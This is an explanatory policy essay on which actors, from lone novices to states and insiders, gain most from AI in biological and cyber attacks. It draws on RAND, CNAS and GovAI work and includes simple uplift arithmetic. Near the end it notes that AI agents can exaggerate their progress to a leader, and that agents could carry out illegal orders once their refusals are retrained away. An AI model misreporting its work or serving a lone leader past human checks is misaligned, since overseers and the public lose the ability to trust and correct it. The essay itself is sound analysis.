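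States have the most to lose from retaliation, but only if the victim can tell who attacked. Egel, Tarini and colleagues (2023), in *Can the United States Deter Threats from Uncertain Origins?*, examined three cases, including SolarWinds, a computer espionage campaign that spread through a software supplier. They concluded that the United States cannot respond effectively when the source, nature and method of a threat are ambiguous. But they also found that adversaries' need to stay ambiguous probably limits how widely they can use such methods. A state might hide its part in a small attack, but few governments could be sure of escaping detection in the investigation that would follow a very large one. The British and American governments took almost eight months to publicly blame Russia for the NotPetya cyberattack.

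### Relative and absolute uplift

Suppose, for illustration, that a model raises a novice's chance of carrying out an attack from 0.01% to 0.1%, and a state's chance from 50% to 60%. The novice's chance grows tenfold and the state's only 1.2-fold. But the state's chance rises by 10 percentage points and the novice's by 0.09, so the absolute increase per attempt is about 111 times as large for the state.

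The comparison changes again when many novices try:

| Who tries | Expected successes without AI | Expected successes with AI | Added by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| One state | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 10 novices | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.009 |
| 111 novices | 0.011 | 0.111 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 novices | 0.1 | 1 | 0.9 |

With 111 novices, AI adds as many successes among the novices as it adds for the state. With 1,000, it adds nine times as many, and the chance that at least one novice succeeds rises from about 10% to 63%. The novices counted here are only those who carry out an attempt, not everyone who asks a chatbot an alarming question.

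Counting successes still leaves out how much harm each one does. The full comparison is:

Harm added by AI = number of attempts × rise in the chance of success × harm per success.

If the state's attack would kill a hundred times as many people as a novice's, it would take about 11,100 novices, not 111, to match it. The number of attempts can shift the comparison just as strongly towards novices. A government may keep a weapon for decades without using it. If the chance that this state attacks in a given year is 1%, AI adds an average of only 0.001 successes a year, and two attempts by novices would add more than that. Disagreements about which actor gains most from AI are therefore often about who will attempt an attack.

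### Who gains what in biology

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review from September 2026, applies the same distinction to biological weapons. According to the review, lone actors mainly gain information and help with troubleshooting, but their lack of expertise and practical skill still holds them back. Organised groups can do more with the same information because they can pool skills and equipment. Insiders are a separate problem because they can get round the checks on identity, authorisation and activity that would catch an outsider. States gain less in relative terms because they start from a high level, but a small improvement may matter more in absolute terms when a state can combine it with specialist staff, private data and automated laboratories.

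The review also suggests that what AI adds depends on a person's existing field. Specialists gain mostly speed and breadth. Experts in a neighbouring field may gain more, because AI can supply the knowledge they lack. Seiichi Endo, the virologist who tried to grow bacteria for Aum Shinrikyo, was in roughly that position. Even specialists may learn a good deal from a model. On a virology troubleshooting test, the leading model scored 43.8%, about twice the specialists' score.

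Laboratory robots could change how lone actors compare with organisations and states. The review describes three experiments in which a robot correctly assembled DNA by following instructions written by an OpenAI model. Another system, BioMARS, used a two-armed robot to grow cells about as well as people do by hand. DNA assembly and cell growth were both core tasks in the Active Site trial. But these robots are more likely to be in a university or company than in someone's home, so insiders, groups and states would probably benefit from them before a lone outsider did. An outsider might eventually get the same help by paying a commercial laboratory, which would have a chance to check the customer.

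This part of the review is based on reasoning and gives no uplift figure for organised groups, insiders or states. It warns against comparing results from written tests with those from laboratories. It recommends that researchers test each kind of user separately on finding information, planning, troubleshooting, practical work and recovering from failure. Testing recovery would be particularly useful because Aum Shinrikyo never recovered from its failures in biology.

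### Easy to block, hard to deter

In August 2026 RAND published a study, with Steph Guerra as lead author, of how to prevent biological attacks that use AI. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) reports that the study sorts possible attackers into six profiles, from an individual or small group with few resources to a "near-peer" state, whose research in AI and the life sciences is close to America's. RAND's older five-tier scale ranked hackers only by their resources. The new study also covers whether defenders can block an attacker, by cutting off something the attack needs, or deter one, by making the attack look pointless or not worth the likely losses.

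Groups driven by ideology are often fairly easy to disrupt but hard to deter, while state programmes are often hard to block but easier to deter. This makes sense because attackers with few resources depend on suppliers who can refuse them, whereas a government can train its own model and make its own DNA. But a government also has cities, an economy and leaders that another government can threaten.

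RAND proposes nine defences in four classes. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) describes the classes by their aims:

- controlling access to dangerous information;
- disrupting access to materials;
- detecting signs of misuse early;
- deterring people from trying.

The controls on information would cover biological data and design tools as well as chatbots. Guerra told Axios that companies already keep much of their own data private, and that she worries more about open tools and data from universities. She suggests giving legitimate scientists tiered access to the riskiest datasets, though this could slow research. For detection, the study recommends that AI companies, DNA suppliers and government agencies share warning signs. An odd DNA order and an odd chatbot conversation may each seem insignificant, but together they could reveal a plan. The study also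 counts public health preparation as a form of deterrence.

Suppose, for illustration, that controls on information, controls on materials and early detection each stop 70% of the unskilled outsiders who reach them. If the three defences work independently, 2.7% of these outsiders get through (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). A state with its own model and its own DNA supply faces only early detection. If that also stops 70% of the state's attempts, 30% get through, and defenders have to rely on deterrence for the rest. In practice the defences are not fully independent, since a model that helps someone write a convincing order to a DNA supplier weakens two of them at once.

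Several of the nine defences would work less well if the United States adopted them alone. The hardest would take more than four years to build, whereas open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only six to twelve months. Guerra told Axios that AI in biology is advancing very fast but that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed".

The study covers only events about ten times as bad as COVID-19 or worse, and focuses on preventing a release rather than coping with one. Governments have recorded roughly 7 million deaths from COVID-19, so by that measure the smallest event in the study would kill about 70 million people, more than a million times the fifty deaths in the American statutes. The study's conclusions may not apply to smaller attacks. Refusing to sell DNA could well stop an unskilled person from starting a pandemic, but it would not stop them from using explosives.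 An insider could also kill dozens with a germ that does not spread between people, without designing anything new.

*Newly created viruses are a warning* (Guerra, 2026) gives some idea of how far a lone outsider is from causing the disasters in the study. In August 2026 scientists reported in *Science* that they had used AI to design new viruses that infect bacteria. Elite researchers in well-equipped laboratories had to build and test hundreds of designs. Guerra writes that models cannot yet design viruses that infect people. She also accepts that access controls will miss some attackers, because some can grow biological material themselves and others are expert enough not to need AI.

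For these attackers, Guerra relies on catching an outbreak early and tracing its source. She argues that many would-be attackers will not begin if they are certain that investigators will find them. The FBI's investigation of the anthrax letters took seven years, which shows how far attackers are from being certain of that. Tracing an engineered virus might be easier or harder, but a patient attacker could reasonably doubt that investigators would succeed.

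An insider may not fit either half of RAND's pattern. Insiders are difficult to block because they already have the material. Deterrence may also fail, even though an insider has a career to lose. If the government was right about Ivins, he attacked partly to save his research.

### Why large actors may be the greater danger

Organisations and states have caused nearly all the large-scale harm described in earlier sections. The leak at Sverdlovsk, NotPetya and the CrowdStrike outage all began inside organisations. So did the Tokyo sarin attack, which counts as large-scale if serious injuries are included. The ILOVEYOU worm is the only possible exception, but nobody has shown that it cost a billion dollars. If AI makes institutions even slightly more capable, it strengthens actors that have already shown they can do this much damage.

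Large actors can also cause harm that is spread across many incidents. Amodei worries more about powerful organisations using AI to seize power than about lone attackers. If one of those organisations succeeded, the American statutes would not cover most of the harm. For example, a government that imprisons 10,000 opponents over five years may never cause fifty deaths in one event.

Harm caused by a state might also be harder to undo. People living under a government that can identify every opponent may have no means of replacing it, so the harm could continue for generations, whereas a pandemic ends and the survivors can prepare for the next one. This is probably the best reason to rank the danger from large actors higher, because no plausible death toll from a single attack fully measures a loss that lasts that long. The argument assumes that AI surveillance would work reliably for decades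 and that the officials who control it would stay united, and neither assumption is certain.

The main reply is that states have long had terrible weapons and seldom use them. CNAS (2024), an American security think tank, judged that states were unlikely to launch large biological attacks in the near term because the weapons are unwieldy and imprecise. It also noted the US State Department's concerns about the possible biological weapons capabilities of North Korea, Iran, Russia and China.

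However, nobody seems to know exactly what has restrained states and terrorists from using biological weapons. CGSR (2026), a research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, reported after a workshop that the near-total absence of biological attacks "has no good explanation". Technical barriers seemed low to the participants, and deterrence weak. Attackers may have found other weapons more promising, or the taboo against disease as a weapon may be stronger than people assume. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's work suggests that the technical barriers are higher than the participants thought. AI could weaken the restraint by helping a state design a more controllable weapon if the restraint comes mostly from the imprecision of biological weapons, but better tools would make less difference if it comes from a taboo.

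### Why lone actors may be the greater danger

Intelligence services can concentrate on the few states with the means to build a biological weapon, but they cannot watch everyone who uses a chatbot. Amodei fears that many malicious but otherwise average people would like to kill on a huge scale. If they had an easy method, he says, "sooner or later one of them will do it" (quoted in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*). In the invented example above, the number of such people, a thousand, more than made up for each one's small chance of success.

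CNAS also gives some evidence that the motive exists. It describes an "unnerving track record" of attempted biological attacks by lone wolves, terrorists and apocalyptic groups, which mostly failed because the work was too complex. If these people lack the ability, a tool that supplies it removes the obstacle that has protected everyone else. Such a tool would change less for states, because they already had the ability and chose not to use it.

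Lone actors are also harder to deter. The threat of sanctions or force may restrain a government, but a lone actor has no territory to defend and may intend to die in the attack.

A person working alone is also hard to detect, because there are no meetings to infiltrate, no payroll and no angry former member to contact the police. But lone actors may be easier to detect than this suggests. *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, a commentary on an earlier RAND report, points out that attackers have to work covertly, while defenders have more money and can draw openly on other people's science. Someone learning laboratory work in secret has to buy equipment, find materials and ask for help, and each of these can leave a trace.

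People who intend no harm can still cause it through carelessness. *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, from the AI policy research centre GovAI, argues that AI will let more people attempt advanced biology, including hobbyists, newcomers and poorly equipped laboratories without proper safety procedures. GovAI calls them "gray zone" actors because their intentions are harmless or unclear. It expects laboratory accidents to be frequent but usually less serious, and misuse to be rarer but often worse. Some accident precautions, such as locking freezers, could also prevent misuse.

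The argument that lone actors could cause large-scale harm depends on two unknown figures, the number of people who would try and their chance of success. Transformer says that warnings on the scale of Amodei's rest on limited evidence, because no attack of that kind has happened. The two sides are also partly discussing different harms. For computer attacks, sabotage and the abuse of political power, large actors look clearly more dangerous in late 2026, since they have better access to targets and more reasons to persist. The argument about lone actors is strongest for a contagious germ, because one success could be enough and the size of the attacker's organisation has little effect on how far the disease spreads. It would become much stronger if a trial showed that novices could do the laboratory work.

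### One person in command of an organisation's AI

A head of government or a company director is one person but not a lone actor, because they have an organisation's money, computers and legal protection. But if AI agents do the work, the leader may no longer need the staff's agreement.

Leaders who need subordinates to cooperate are limited in what they can do, because subordinates can refuse an order, carry it out slowly or tell outsiders, as Ken Alibek did about the Soviet biological weapons programme. Suppose a plan needs 20 people and each has a 10% chance of refusing or reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that they all go along with it is about 12%. If AI reduces the staff to three, that chance rises to 73%. The limit is often weaker in practice than in this example, though rarely absent, because real subordinates influence one another, and shared crimes or fear can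 hold a group together, as they did in Aum Shinrikyo.

Some computer operations already need fewer people. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic attributed to China, AI did most of the work and people mainly approved it. An intelligence chief with such a system could order an attack on political opponents and involve very few officers. Other kinds of work still need many people. A biological weapons programme needs laboratory staff, and a government that wants to arrest people still needs police to go to their homes.

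A leader who replaced staff with AI agents would also have no specialists to check the agents' reports. AI agents can exaggerate their progress, as Asahara's followers did, so the leader might order an attack that failed or spread much further than intended.

RAND's trade-off might not hold for a ruler with Asahara's beliefs and a state's resources, who would be hard both to block and to deter. Most states are easier to deter than small groups, partly because many of the people who run them want to survive and keep what they have. If one person could launch an attack alone, deterrence would depend on that person's judgement.

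Access controls would not help much against a leader, who may be the one deciding who gets access. A model trained to refuse illegal orders could partly replace the check that subordinates provide when they refuse. But developers can retrain their models, so this would protect the public only if the leader could not have the refusals removed. An organisation could make removing them harder by requiring several people to approve any change to the model and keeping the records where the leader cannot alter them, though it would then depend again on staff being willing to refuse.
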